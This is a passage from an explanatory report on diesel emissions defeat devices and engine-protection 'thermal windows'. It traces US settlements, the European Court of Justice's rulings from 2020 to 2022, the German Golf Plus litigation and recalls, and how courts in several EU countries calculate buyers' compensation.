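| Fiat Chrysler | About 104,000 Jeeps and Ram 1500s, model years 2014–2016 | Undisclosed software and defeat devices | $305 million | None in the civil settlement |
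| Daimler | About 250,000 Mercedes cars and vans, model years 2009–2016 | Undisclosed software and defeat devices | $875 million | None |
| Cummins | About 630,000 Ram 2500s and 3500s, model years 2013–2019 | Defeat devices | $1.675 billion, covering both groups of trucks | None |
| Cummins | About 330,000 Ram 2500s and 3500s, model years 2019–2023 | Undisclosed software | As above | None |

Daimler's settlement with the authorities came to about $1.5 billion, including penalties, repairs and measures to offset the pollution, and Cummins's came to more than $2 billion. The Cummins penalty was the largest the United States had ever obtained under the Clean Air Act. Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary was the only one of these companies to admit wrongdoing. In 2022 it pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy to mislead regulators and customers about the emission controls on more than 100,000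 vehicles, and agreed to pay about $300 million in fines and forfeiture.

Because the companies settled, no American court decided whether their engines had needed protection. Enforcement of the disclosure duty was also slow. Cummins's trucks had been on sale for about a decade when the company settled, and regulators had to find the software before they could show that the applications had left it out. But they did not then have to prove what anyone at the company thought the exception meant.

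European researchers found similar software in newer Mercedes cars, but no comparable consequence followed. The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) describes tests of a C180 and a C200 in which both EGR and SCR became less effective at air temperatures of around 12 °C. The researchers thought American regulators would probably consider these strategies illegal. In Europe, their legality still depended on whether the carmaker could justify them.

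## The European Court of Justice narrows the exception, 2020 to 2022

While German courts were dismissing buyers' claims because a carmaker's reading of the exception was arguable, judges in France and Austria asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (often called the European Court of Justice) what the exception meant. Only that court can settle the meaning of an EU regulation for every member state. It interpreted the engine-protection exception in five judgments between December 2020 and November 2022.

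Each judgment answered questions from a national court. The judges in Luxembourg interpret EU law, while the national court establishes the facts and decides the case. Before the judges rule, an advocate general, an independent adviser to the court, usually proposes answers, which they may reject.

### Test recognition in Paris

The first judgment, *CLCV and Others* of 17 December 2020, arose from a criminal investigation in Paris into a carmaker known in the court papers only as X. The company had allegedly sold diesels with software that distorted the results of type-approval tests. Autocar's *Dieselgate* identifies the carmaker as Volkswagen.

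The judges held that an emission control system includes both equipment that cleans the exhaust and technology, such as EGR, that prevents some of the NOx from forming. Volkswagen had argued that only the first kind counts. If the judges had agreed, software that turned EGR down could not have been a defeat device, and carmakers would have needed no exception for most thermal windows. The judges also held that software is an "element of design" if it acts on the emission controls and makes them less effective. Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) notes that a device that improves emission control in approval tests remains a defeat device even if the improvement occasionally occurs on the road too.

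The judges then had to interpret "damage" and "accident", which the regulation does not define. They defined an accident as an unforeseen, sudden event that causes damage or danger. For "damage", they drew on the *Opinion of Advocate General Sharpston* (2020), which used the French dictionary Le Petit Robert to define *dégât* as harm that generally has a violent or sudden cause. To qualify for the exception, a defeat device therefore has to protect the engine against sudden and exceptional damage. Clogging and ageing do not qualify, because they are foreseeable and part of an engine's normal operation. Only an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific danger while someone is driving can justify a device.

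Most carmakers that defended their thermal windows in 2016 had named deposits as a reason, but the Court of Justice of the European Union had now ruled that clogging alone did not justify the exception. In May 2021 it decided three more cases with identical questions in a short order, *CLCV and Others* (2021). All these cases concerned software that recognised the test, so carmakers could still hope for a different answer about thermal windows.

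### Three Austrian buyers

Three Austrian courts had already asked the Court about thermal windows. Each case involved a Euro 5 Volkswagen with the EA189 engine and the software update that replaced test recognition with a thermal window. *GSMB Invest* concerned a Caddy. In *Volkswagen* (C-134/20), a consumer bought a Touran in 2013 and later accepted the update at the importer's request. In *Porsche Inter Auto* (C-145/20), a consumer bought his car from an independent Volkswagen dealer in December 2013 and had the update installed in February 2017.

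The Austrian courts disagreed about the thermal window. The appeal court in Linz thought it lawful because the engine needed it, while the court in Klagenfurt thought it unlawful. The court in Eisenstadt could not establish whether the engine needed it, or whether the car's pollution controls would have lasted long enough without it. The Austrian Supreme Court doubted that an exception could cover a device that operated so often.

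*Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (2021), a joint opinion on the three cases, also gives new details of how the KBA approved the update. On 20 December 2016, the KBA wrote to Volkswagen that the software would bring cars like the one in *Porsche Inter Auto* back into conformity. The European Commission published its guidance on judging such strategies five weeks later. According to the Eisenstadt court, the KBA had no information about the Touran's new software because it had not asked for any. Auto Krainer, the dealer that sold the Caddy, maintained that the KBA had reviewed the update in depth. The KBA may have reviewed test results without seeing the software's settings, which would partly reconcile the two accounts. Neither Rantos nor the judges resolved the disagreement.

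### Normal use and European weather

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on all three cases on 14 July 2022. It set out its reasoning on thermal windows in *GSMB Invest*, starting with whether the window was a defeat device.

Auto Krainer and Volkswagen argued that normal use meant the conditions of the official laboratory test, which the window covered. The judges held that it means real driving conditions, "such as are usually present in the territory of the European Union". Regulation 715/2007 obliges carmakers to limit emissions effectively throughout a car's normal life, and the laboratory test does not reproduce normal driving. The judges saw no relevant difference between software that makes a car comply only during the test and a window that covers the test but not normal driving.

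In January 2021 the German Federal Court of Justice had relied on that difference to decide whether a carmaker had behaved reprehensibly. The European Court of Justice instead had to decide whether the ban covered the carmaker's software, and a company can break the ban without deceiving anyone.

The German government did not support the carmakers on this point, telling the court that Europe's approval authorities now agreed that normal conditions meant real European ones. It also said that a window giving full EGR only between 15 and 33 °C was prohibited given current technology, because 15 °C is well above Germany's average temperature and carmakers could widen the range. By tying this view to current technology, the government could still defend older cars and windows with lower thresholds.

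Rantos compared the window with official weather records. Germany's annual average temperature stayed between 9.6 and 10.4 °C from 2017 to 2019. Poland's averages were similar, and France's were between 13 and 14 °C. Austria's average altitude is about 900 metres, so a limit of 1,000 metres excludes many Austrian roads. Rantos also used the EU's later road-test rules as a benchmark, although they did not apply to these cars. Those rules treat 0 °C as a moderate temperature.

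The judges treated it as undisputed that temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres are normal in the EU. They found support in the cold-start condition in Article 3(9) of the implementing rules, although that condition covers exhaust treatment devices, not EGR. They did not need this support, since 10 °C is normal for a spring morning in Austria.

### Whether a clogged valve damages the engine

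The window was therefore a defeat device, and Volkswagen could defend it as lawful only under the exception. The judges read the exception strictly, as EU courts generally do with exceptions to a rule.

The judges first distinguished the engine from the parts that the window mainly protects. The Eisenstadt court had described the EGR valve as an integral part of the engine. The Commission disagreed, and the judges sided with it because an annex to the implementing rules lists engine parameters and pollution control parameters separately, with EGR and particulate filters on the pollution control list. A device that protects only the valve, the cooler or the filter therefore falls outside the exception.

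The annex is weak support for this conclusion. It sets out when an authority may extend an approval from one model to similar ones, and its drafters were probably not thinking about defeat devices. A better argument for the same result is that carmakers could exploit a broader exception. If protecting an emission control were enough to qualify, a carmaker could fit a fragile one and then switch it off to protect it, so carmakers with the weakest parts would be allowed to pollute the most.

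Auto Krainer, Volkswagen and the German government also challenged the definition of damage from the Paris case. They argued that an accident has to be sudden, but damage can build up over years until regular maintenance can no longer prevent it. Their point about the wording was fair, because if damage must also be sudden, the word "accident" adds little. The German text of the regulation uses *Beschädigung*, which covers any effect that changes an object's material or impairs its use, and the English word "damage" does not imply suddenness either.

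Rantos consulted more dictionaries and conceded that none of the new definitions mentions a sudden event. But they did not contradict the recent interpretation, so he saw no reason to abandon it. The judges agreed, and said that their reading also rested on the regulation's purpose and on the need to interpret exceptions strictly.

The dictionary definitions slightly favour the carmakers' reading, particularly since the EU had taken the phrase from American rules written in English. The purpose of the ban favours the court's reading, because every diesel with EGR gradually accumulates deposits. If gradual fouling justified a device, every maker could claim the exception for every car and the ban would have no effect. The court could have counted slow damage only when it was severe and maintenance could not prevent it. That would have fitted the English and German wording better, but it would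 have left regulators arguing with engineers about rates of wear, as in 2016.

### Fire and loss of power

The carmakers avoided this difficulty by arguing that a slow process could end in a jammed valve, sudden loss of power or fire. Rantos thought these arguments deserved careful consideration. He accepted that a defeat device could be lawful if a faulty valve would suddenly affect the engine itself and regular, proper maintenance could not prevent the fault. He reasoned that if maintenance can prevent the fault, the danger is avoidable and the device is unnecessary.

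The judges also accepted that a device may qualify for the exception if the car strictly needs it to avoid "immediate risks of damage or accident to the engine". The risk may come from a malfunction in the EGR system, but it must be serious enough to create a specific hazard when someone drives the car.

It is hard for a thermal window to meet this test. Suppose a valve would probably jam after 100,000 km of cold driving with full EGR. The software turns EGR down on the first cold morning of the car's life, when the valve is clean and there is no immediate danger. The carmaker can answer that the danger accumulates over many cold mornings and that nobody can predict when the valve will jam, but that is the gradual build-up the judges had excluded. A carmaker would have a better case if a single cold journey could stop the engine, for instance because ice formed in the intake.

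The judges also relied on the word "and" in the exception, which refers to protecting the engine "and" safe operation of the vehicle. They held that a device must meet both conditions, a reading the English High Court has since rejected. In practice, requiring both adds little to the rest of their test because, as Rantos noted, sudden engine damage that endangers a driver also meets the safe-operation condition. That condition matters mainly when the harm is expensive but not dangerous, such as a fault that stops the engine from starting in the owner's garage.

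### Cost and alternative technology

Auto Krainer and the German government wanted the court to interpret "need" by considering manufacturers' economic interests and the technology that was usual at the time of approval.

The judges answered that the legislators had already weighed those interests when they set the emission limits. Carmakers could choose any technology that worked. High research costs, an expensive component or more frequent servicing for the owner could not justify a defeat device. Rantos cited the principle that public health takes precedence over economic considerations. A defeat device is needed only if, at the time of type approval, "no other technical solution" could avoid the immediate risk.

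In 2016 carmakers could explain why their own valves would clog at 10 °C. After *GSMB Invest*, this condition also required them to show that nobody could have built a valve, cooler or control system that avoided the danger. Peugeot-Citroën told the French panel that it had widened its EGR range for Euro 5, and a buyer could use that kind of evidence against another company. The German government said that windows played only a minor role in the most modern Euro 6 engines because these have radiators that cool the intake air, but that these engines still need an EGR system at extreme temperatures such as −10 °C.

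Carmakers can reasonably complain that the court required the best technology while saying that it required none in particular. Because the test applies at the date of approval, at least they cannot be judged against technology developed later. But the judges referred to the approval of "that device or the vehicle equipped with it", and for an updated car the two approvals can be years apart. The KBA accepted the new software in 2016, by which time engineers knew better ways to protect a valve. However, a software update cannot add a cooler bypass to an existing engine. Volkswagen has a much better chance if a national court asks what was possible in 2016 without new parts than if it asks what was possible when engineers designed the engine.

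### How much of the year

Under the last test in *GSMB Invest*, a defeat device that operates during most of the year in normal driving cannot qualify for the exception, even if the carmaker meets all the other tests. The judges acknowledged that the regulation does not state this condition, but they inferred it because the exception would otherwise apply more often than the ban. Rantos had not proposed it in his answers, but the Austrian Supreme Court had suggested something close to it in its question.

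The court did not say how to measure "most of the year", as Hogan Lovells pointed out, but its reasoning suggests that the dividing line is half the year. Auto Krainer had also disputed the temperature threshold, saying that full EGR continued down to 10 °C outdoors. The national averages that Rantos collected allow a rough estimate of how much this matters.

The calculation assumes that hourly temperatures over a year form a bell curve around the annual average, with a standard deviation of 8 °C, so about two thirds of hours fall within 8 °C of the average. The share of hours below a threshold is Φ((threshold − average) ÷ 8), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For Germany in 2018, with an average of 10.4 °C, the share below 15 °C is Φ(4.6 ÷ 8), or 72 per cent, and the share below 10 °C is Φ(−0.4 ÷ 8), or 48 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other years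 and places.

| Place and year | Average (°C) | Hours below 15 °C | Hours below 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 2017 | 9.6 | 75% | 52% |
| Germany 2018 | 10.4 | 72% | 48% |
| Germany 2019 | 10.2 | 73% | 49% |
| Vienna 2017 | 11.6 | 66% | 42% |
| Vienna 2018 | 12.4 | 63% | 38% |
| Poland 2017 | 9.0 | 77% | 55% |
| France 2018 | 13.9 | 55% | 31% |

With a threshold of 15 °C, the device operates during most of the year everywhere in the table, so the carmaker loses. With a threshold of 10 °C, it operates for almost exactly half the year in Germany, so the same car would fail the test there in 2017 and pass it in 2018. It would also fail in Poland and pass in France, although its type approval is valid in both.

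The averages are official figures, but the spread of 8 °C is an assumption. With a spread of 7 or 9 °C, the German figure for 15 °C in 2018 becomes 74 or 70 per cent respectively, while the figure for 10 °C stays at 48 per cent. Real temperatures only roughly follow a bell curve, so 48 and 52 per cent are both best read as "about half". National averages also hide local differences, and a court would need hourly records from a particular place to get a precise answer.

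A court would also have to choose what to count. The Austrian Supreme Court counted months and found that Vienna's average temperature was below 15 °C in six months of 2018. That is exactly half the year, so by this count the device did not operate for most of the year. Counting hours instead puts 63 per cent of the year below 15 °C, because nights in May and September are often cold. Counting hours of driving would lower the share again, because people drive more by day than at night. A judge could find against a 15 °C window by most of these methods, but the result for a 10 °C window depends largely on the method.

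### Volkswagen's reply

The court had not decided whether any particular car broke the law. It accepted the Austrian courts' description of the window because only national courts can find facts in this procedure. Those courts still had to establish whether a faulty valve could suddenly damage the engine and endanger the driver, and whether another technical solution had existed.

Volkswagen used this to present the judgments as a victory. According to Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022), a Reuters report, the company said that its thermal windows "remain permissible" under the court's criteria and protect drivers against immediate and serious risks. It also said that the window in these cars began at an outdoor temperature of 10 °C and that EGR remained "100% active" even below that.

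Volkswagen was right that the court had not banned all thermal windows, and Hogan Lovells read the judgments the same way. A 10 °C threshold might also pass the "most of the year" test. The rest of Volkswagen's claim is less convincing. The judges had rejected its argument about the laboratory test and the industry's argument about gradual damage, and nobody had yet proved the immediate risk on which Volkswagen now relied. Its description of the software also conflicts with Auto Krainer's, in which EGR fell gradually to zero between 10 and −5 °C. Perhaps Volkswagen meant that the system stayed on at a lower rate, which would be a different claim.

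The judges also left open what happens when a national court cannot tell whether an engine needs its window, as in Eisenstadt. Rantos answered that the court should remember that the exception must be interpreted strictly. The judges allowed a device only if it was "established" that the device met the need, which suggests that a carmaker without proof should lose.

### What a buyer could claim

Buyers gained more from the rulings on sales law. Porsche Inter Auto, the dealer, had argued that customers expect to drive safely and do not care whether a car meets every regulation. The judges held that a car with a prohibited defeat device does not have the quality that a consumer can reasonably expect, even if its type approval is still valid. The KBA's approval of the update was therefore not enough by itself to defeat a claim.

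Under the directive that applied to these sales, a buyer can cancel the contract only if the defect is more than minor and the seller has failed to repair or replace the car properly. The Austrian Supreme Court had found that the consumer in *Porsche Inter Auto* would have bought the car even if he had known about the software. The European Court of Justice still held that the defect was not minor. Rantos had compared the case to ordering a red car and receiving a blue one, and he thought a hypothetical willingness to buy was too uncertain to decide the matter.

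It also makes no difference that Volkswagen installed the window after the sale, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the three cases, *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022). Rantos argued that otherwise a manufacturer could sell a compliant car and later replace its emission control with a worse one.

Buyers have these rights against the seller, and only for a limited time. The German Mercedes buyer whose case reached the Federal Court of Justice in 2021 had already lost his contractual claims.

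### Environmental groups and the Golf Plus

The rulings did not oblige the KBA to reverse its approval of the update. Volkswagen had no reason to challenge the approval, and German law normally lets a person challenge an official decision only if it affects that person's own rights. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental association, nevertheless sued over the approval of the same kind of update for the Volkswagen Golf Plus. The German government said the association had no right to bring the case.

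The administrative court in Schleswig considered the thermal window a defeat device, according to the Climate Litigation Database. It asked the Court of Justice whether the association could sue and whether the exception could justify the window. In *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (C-873/19), decided on 8 November 2022, the Court held that a recognised environmental association must be able to challenge an approval that may breach the ban on defeat devices. It based this right on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public rights in environmental matters. Noerr's *ECJ expands standing to bring an action to EU vehicle type approvals* explains that EU law takes precedence over the German restrictions on standing. An approval authority that accepted a carmaker's engineering claims too easily might now have to defend its decision in court against an association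 with no commercial interest in the car.

On the exception, the judges repeated the tests from July and described the window as identical to the earlier one. But the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Approved environmental associations must be able to bring legal proceedings* (2022) gives a much gentler curve than the one the Austrian courts described. The Golf Plus runs EGR at full strength above 15 °C and at 85 per cent between −9 and 11 °C, and switches it off only below −9 °C.

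The bell curve for Germany in 2018 shows how much the effects of these curves differ over a year. The last column of the table gives the average EGR rate over all hours, as a percentage of full EGR.

| Car | Hours with reduced EGR | Hours with no EGR | Average EGR over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caddy, buyer's account | 72% | 25% | 52% |
| Caddy, seller's account | 48% | 3% | 81% |
| Golf Plus | 72% | 1% | 90% |

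If any reduction counts as the device operating, the Golf Plus fails the "most of the year" test as clearly as the Caddy does on the buyer's account. On the seller's account, the Caddy just passes, although it loses about twice as much EGR over the year as the Golf Plus. Counting only hours in which EGR stops completely has the opposite problem, because all three would pass, including a car that runs without EGR for a quarter of the year.

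A court could avoid both results by asking how much extra NOx the software causes and when. The judges moved toward this approach when they described the device as one that keeps emissions within the limit only inside the window. But the Golf Plus's EGR curve does not show whether the car exceeds the limit at 85 per cent of full EGR, so someone would have to measure its emissions at that level. The judges left the Schleswig court to decide whether the engine needed the window.

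## What the rulings changed in the EU, 2023 to 2026

On 20 February 2023 the administrative court in Schleswig decided the Golf Plus case, applying the tests set by the EU Court of Justice. It held that the KBA should not have approved Volkswagen's software update and ordered the authority to make the cars comply with EU law. Appeals then delayed the order for years. Meanwhile, German owners could claim compensation more easily, though usually for only a small part of the purchase price.

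### What the KBA knew about the Golf Plus

The judgment in Schleswig-Holsteinisches Verwaltungsgericht (2023) describes how the KBA came to approve the update. In October 2015 Volkswagen prepared a presentation for the transport minister and the KBA. The presentation described the test recognition as a way to optimise noise and the soot load of the particulate filter, and proposed running the cars only in the mode with the lowest NOx. The KBA's recall order of 15 October named only the test recognition as illegal and required Volkswagen to have each replacement approved before installing it.

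The KBA's test plan for these approvals required Volkswagen to list every defeat device it considered lawful, describe what triggered each one and how it affected emissions, and confirm that there were no others. The KBA would then assess "formally" whether the devices were lawful and check their effects as far as necessary. Volkswagen sorted the cars into technical groups and supplied at least one test car from each, and the KBA also tested cars it chose itself.

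Volkswagen applied for approval of the Golf group on 22 April 2016. In a note dated 28 April, the KBA recorded that the test car met the limits in the official procedure and had a thermal window at low temperatures. The KBA approved the update on 20 June.

The Eisenstadt court had found that the KBA knew nothing about the Touran's new software because it had not asked. For the Golf group, the KBA did ask, and its staff noticed the window. The passages of the test plan quoted in the judgment require a description of each device but not proof that the engine needs it. The KBA could therefore follow its plan and approve a thermal window without anyone testing the claim of engine protection.

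The KBA also measured NOx from another car of the same family in its own driving cycle.

| Outdoor temperature | NOx (mg/km) | Multiple of the Euro 5 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 284 | 1.6 |
| 10 °C | 264 | 1.5 |
| 8 °C | 433 | 2.4 |

The KBA told the court that these results showed the car reduced EGR only below 10 °C. If so, the window excludes nearly half the hours of an average German year. The car also exceeded the 180 mg/km limit at all three temperatures, although that limit did not apply on the road.

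The 64 per cent jump in NOx between 10 and 8 °C is hard to explain from the EGR curve in the EU court's press release, which shows a constant rate of 85 per cent from −9 to 11 °C. Either the software reduced EGR by more than this curve shows, or something else in that run raised the NOx. Three single measurements are not enough to tell which.

### The order and the appeals

The Schleswig court annulled the KBA's approval for five versions of the 2.0-litre Golf Plus. It required the KBA to take "the necessary measures" while respecting the court's view of the law, but did not specify them. They could include new software, new hardware or, if neither worked, taking cars off the road.

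Deutsche Umwelthilfe, the association that brought the case, wanted a much wider result. It said as many as 10 million vehicles might need retrofits or have to leave the roads, and it planned to take action against BMW and Mercedes as well, according to Bloomberg News' *Volkswagen Emission Software is Faulty, German Court Rules*.

In January 2024 the same court ruled that the KBA's 2016 approvals for 62 more models with the EA189 engine were also unlawful. electrive's *Diesel scandal* (2024) reports that the judges required exhaust cleaning to work between −15 and 40 °C. They rejected software that weakened it below 10 °C, above 1,000 metres or after 15 minutes of idling. The EU's road test for newer cars covers a narrower range, from −7 to 35 °C. Even Peugeot-Citroën, which claimed one of the widest ranges in 2016, gave a lower limit of about −10 °C.

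The KBA and Volkswagen appealed against the Golf Plus judgment. The higher administrative court in Schleswig dismissed both appeals on 25 September 2025 and found two prohibited devices in the updated car, according to AFP's report of that day. Volkswagen said the decision was not final and it would take the case further. Until it is settled whether the Federal Administrative Court will admit another appeal, the KBA's duty to act is not final. The KBA first approved these types of car between 2008 and 2011, so each further year of litigation leaves fewer of them to repair.

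The courts also had to decide who may see the KBA's reasoning. Deutsche Umwelthilfe asked for the recall and approval decisions on more than 120 models, and Mercedes sued to stop the disclosure. The Schleswig administrative court dismissed the suit, according to a press release from Deutsche Umwelthilfe, which pointed out that the court had already decided the same question in another case in 2018. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a party to the dispute, also accused Mercedes of playing for time. Whatever its motive, the suit delayed disclosure, and without these documents an outsider has little chance of challenging an approval.

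### New guidance and new recalls

The Commission published new guidance on auxiliary emission strategies in early 2023 to reflect the court's rulings. Its 2017 guidance had already put the burden of proof on carmakers. The larger change was in the law. An authority could disregard the Commission's advice in 2017, but after the 2022 judgments it was bound by the court's interpretation, and environmental groups could sue.

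The KBA began to apply that interpretation to cars already on the road. In autumn 2026 Audi had to recall V6 diesel versions of the A4, A5, A6 and Q5 built between July 2007 and August 2012. According to Autohaus' *Audi ruft alte V6-TDI-Modelle zurück*, the KBA's reason was that the cars reduced EGR depending on temperature in a way that did not comply with the regulation or with the EU court's judgments of July 2022. The KBA had accepted such a reduction in the EA189 cars in 2016.

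Volkswagen had to recall its large Phaeton saloon for a similar reason, as reported in AUTO BILD's *Warum werden 10.000 VW Phaeton zurückgerufen?*. The recall covers 12,085 cars worldwide, 9,882 of them in Germany, built between November 2008 and September 2015 with a three-litre V6, according to headtopics' *VW-Rückruf*, a retelling of the AUTO BILD report. The ICCT estimated in 2025 that 16 million diesels with suspicious emissions were still in use in the EU and the UK, so the recall reaches fewer than one in a thousand of them.

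The fix for the Phaeton is free and takes about an hour. A Volkswagen spokesman said that the new software adjusts the thermal window, which suggests that the car will still have one. He did not give the new temperatures or the effect on NOx, so owners cannot tell whether the emissions controls will work fully in winter or only at temperatures a few degrees lower than before. Earlier updates had left EA189 cars well above the limit, and Deutsche Umwelthilfe has kept asking for new hardware. In *Europäische Richtungsentscheidung zur Sauberen Luft*, a press release of October 2026, it still wanted carmakers to pay for the retrofit or removal of more than eight million diesels.

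Other orders remain in dispute. In 2025 a judge at the Oberlandesgericht Celle, a civil appeal court, refused a carmaker's request to postpone an owner's claim until the KBA had ruled on the company's objection to a KBA order of 13 December 2023. The objection was still pending more than a year after the order.

### A claim against the carmaker

German buyers had mostly lost their cases because they had to prove that a carmaker's staff knew the thermal window was illegal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's decision in *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21) on 21 March 2023 gave them another way to seek compensation.

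QB had bought a used Mercedes C 220 CDI whose software reduced EGR in cold air. EU law requires carmakers to supply each car with a certificate of conformity, which states that the car meets all the rules in force when it left the factory. The judges held that this certificate creates a direct link between carmaker and buyer. The type-approval rules therefore protect individual buyers as well as the public, which the Cologne judges had denied in the case of the other C 220 CDI buyer. If a prohibited device has caused a buyer loss, the member state must give the buyer a right to compensation from the carmaker. Each country may decide how to calculate the sum, provided its rules do not make adequate compensation impossible or excessively difficult to obtain.

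On 26 June 2023, the German Federal Court of Justice changed its case law to let buyers claim for negligence (VIa ZR 335/21). The buyer keeps the car and claims the difference between the price and what the car was worth at the time of purchase, given the risk that an authority might restrict its use. Judges estimate this loss at between 5 and 15 per cent of the price, based on how serious the breach was, how much the carmaker was to blame and how likely restrictions were. They do not need an expert to do so. A buyer who wants to return the car and recover most of the price still has to prove intentional wrongdoing.

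The burden of proof is now split between the buyer, who must show that the car has a defeat device, and the carmaker, who must show that the engine-protection exception covers it. The law also presumes that the carmaker was at fault unless the company proves that it was not even negligent. PwC Deutschland's *Mehr Durchblick beim Thermofenster* (2023) predicted that the judgment would help courts clear their backlog and might attract new claimants.

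The buyer's part of the burden can still decide a case. In one case published by the law firm Gansel Rechtsanwälte, the carmaker said that EGR was fully active from −24 to 70 °C. The owner did not contradict this in enough detail, so the lower court accepted it, found no prohibited device and dismissed the claim. The owner has appealed. Few buyers can check such a figure, because they would need either the engine software or expensive tests in cold air.

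### What a buyer receives

The Mercedes in the Federal Court's case of January 2021 cost €32,106.20. Under the new rule, the buyer's loss would be 5 to 15 per cent of that price, or between €1,605 and €4,816. If a judge chose 10 per cent, the loss would be €3,211, and the car would have been worth €28,896 at the time of purchase.

The court then has to consider the benefit the owner got from the car. The value of its use is usually the price multiplied by the distance the owner drove, divided by the distance the car could still be expected to cover when the owner bought it. The court adds the car's remaining value at the time of the final hearing. It reduces the compensation only if the total exceeds €28,896, and then only by the excess.

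The table assumes an expected life of 250,000 km and invented but plausible resale values.

| Distance driven | Value of the use | Resale value | Total | Excess over €28,896 | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 km | €12,842 | €12,000 | €24,842 | None | €3,211 |
| 175,000 km | €22,474 | €7,000 | €29,474 | €579 | €2,632 |
| 200,000 km | €25,685 | €5,000 | €30,685 | €1,789 | €1,421 |
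| 225,000 km | €28,896 | €3,500 | €32,396 | €3,500 | €0 |

An owner who sells early or drives little keeps the full amount, while one who drives the car to the end of its life may get nothing. Since the court counts the distance driven up to the final hearing, a slow lawsuit reduces the award, and these lawsuits are slow. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2025) set aside an appeal court's August 2022 decision against an owner. In December it partly set aside a judgment from June 2022. Both cases went back for another hearing.

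Bavarian courts have also held that a software update can cancel the claim by making up for the whole loss, if the KBA has approved the update and it significantly reduces the risk of restrictions on the car. The Schleswig litigation matters to individual owners because, if the KBA approved an update unlawfully, the risk of restrictions remains and it is difficult to see what loss the update has made up for.

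Actual awards are small. In July 2025 the regional court LG München II (2025) awarded an owner €2,235 plus interest but made him pay 67 per cent of the costs. That judgment went to appeal. After a hearing in April 2026, the Thüringer Oberlandesgericht (2026) in Jena awarded €1,287.50 plus interest to an owner who had sued in 2020 and lost in the first court. She had to pay all the costs, which may well have exceeded her award. German courts divide costs mainly according to how much of the claim each side wins, and many owners had sued for most of the purchase price under the older rule. An owner who now claims only 10 per cent of the price is less likely to owe most of the costs, but many will not sue at all for a few thousand euros.

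Austria's civil code, by contrast, gives priority to restoring the situation that existed before the damage, so a buyer can in principle ask the carmaker to take back the car and refund the price less an allowance for use. The Austrian Supreme Court ruled on a diesel case on 27 June 2023 (1 Ob 149/22a), a day after the German judgment. Full refunds would cost a carmaker far more per car than the German percentages, although the allowance for use reduces them over time in much the same way.

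### Whether the regulator's approval is an excuse

After the German ruling, carmakers relied mainly on the KBA's conduct. They argued that a company isn't negligent if it reads the law the same way as the authority that applies it. German law recognises this defence as an unavoidable mistake of law, and some courts accepted it. These courts held that a type approval could excuse a carmaker if it covered the device in its actual form and in every relevant detail. A few even excused companies that had never asked the KBA, as long as it would have confirmed their reading of the law.

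This argument has some force. A KBA note of April 2016 recorded Volkswagen's thermal window, and the authority approved it two months later and then defended it in two courts. The German government argued before the EU's highest court in Luxembourg that slow damage could justify a device. That court did not rule on the exception until December 2020, when the Euro 5 cars had been on the road for years. Thomas Koch, a professor and engine specialist, argues in *Motorenexperte hofft auf Revision* that an engine has to respond to cold air and low air pressure for physical reasons, and that lawmakers knew about these functions and accepted them. He wants the Federal Administrative Court to correct the Schleswig judgment because he thinks it affects every diesel in the EU, including future ones.

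On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Volkswagen's defence in C-666/23. According to its press release, *Ein Automobilhersteller kann sich nicht deshalb von seiner Haftung für eine unzulässige Abschalteinrichtung entlasten* (2025), a carmaker cannot escape liability for a prohibited device on the ground that the car has an EU type approval. The defence that the KBA would have given approval looks even weaker, since it relies on an approval that was never given.

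Apart from the wording of the law, there are good reasons not to let approval excuse a carmaker. A buyer has no influence over the authority and no access to its file. If approval were an excuse, buyers would lose their claims wherever an authority had been careless, which is where they need them most. The carmaker also influences what the authority knows. Daimler had allegedly told the KBA only that stored tables controlled EGR, without mentioning temperature, and a company can't fairly rely on a regulator's acceptance of something the company didn't disclose.

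The dates also weaken Volkswagen's position. The KBA accepted the Golf Plus window in 2016, long after engineers had designed the car, so Volkswagen did not rely on that acceptance when it sold the cars. It had also concealed its test recognition until 2015. At most, Volkswagen can claim that because the KBA accepted the window in 2016, it would also have done so in 2008. That is likely, but it mostly shows that the KBA's approval meant little.

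Koch's point about physics holds up better, since a diesel engine does behave differently at −15 °C. But the EU court's test requires proof of an immediate danger, and a general appeal to physics does not prove such a danger at 8 or 10 °C.

Carmakers also gained something from the ruling of August 2025. The judges allowed Germany's deduction for use and its cap of 15 per cent, provided that the owner still receives adequate compensation, but they set no minimum. An owner in the last row of the table gets nothing, and German courts will have to decide whether that is adequate. A carmaker can say that the owner drove the car for its whole life and no authority ever took it off the road. The owner can answer that he overpaid on the first day and that the deduction grew while the carmaker contested the claim. The owner's argument seems stronger where the carmaker caused most of the delay.

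### Cases in France, Italy and the Netherlands

The French panel of 2016 had suggested that the consumer-protection authority investigate, and the authority's findings went to prosecutors in Paris. In 2021 investigating magistrates placed Renault, Peugeot, Citroën, Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler under formal investigation for deceiving buyers. This is not a finding of guilt, and the companies deny the accusation. To prove deception, prosecutors have to show more than that a thermal window fails the EU court's tests, a difficulty similar to the one that defeated German buyers' claims before 2023.

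Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 for misleading advertising and for selling cars with software that recognised the emissions test. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018. Volkswagen accepted that fine, then argued that Italy was punishing it again for the same conduct. In September 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Italy could not uphold its fine if the facts were the same and the German decision had become final first, even though the Italian authority had acted earlier (C-27/22). It left the Italian courts to decide whether the facts were the same. The engine-protection exception played no part because the fine concerned the test-recognition software.

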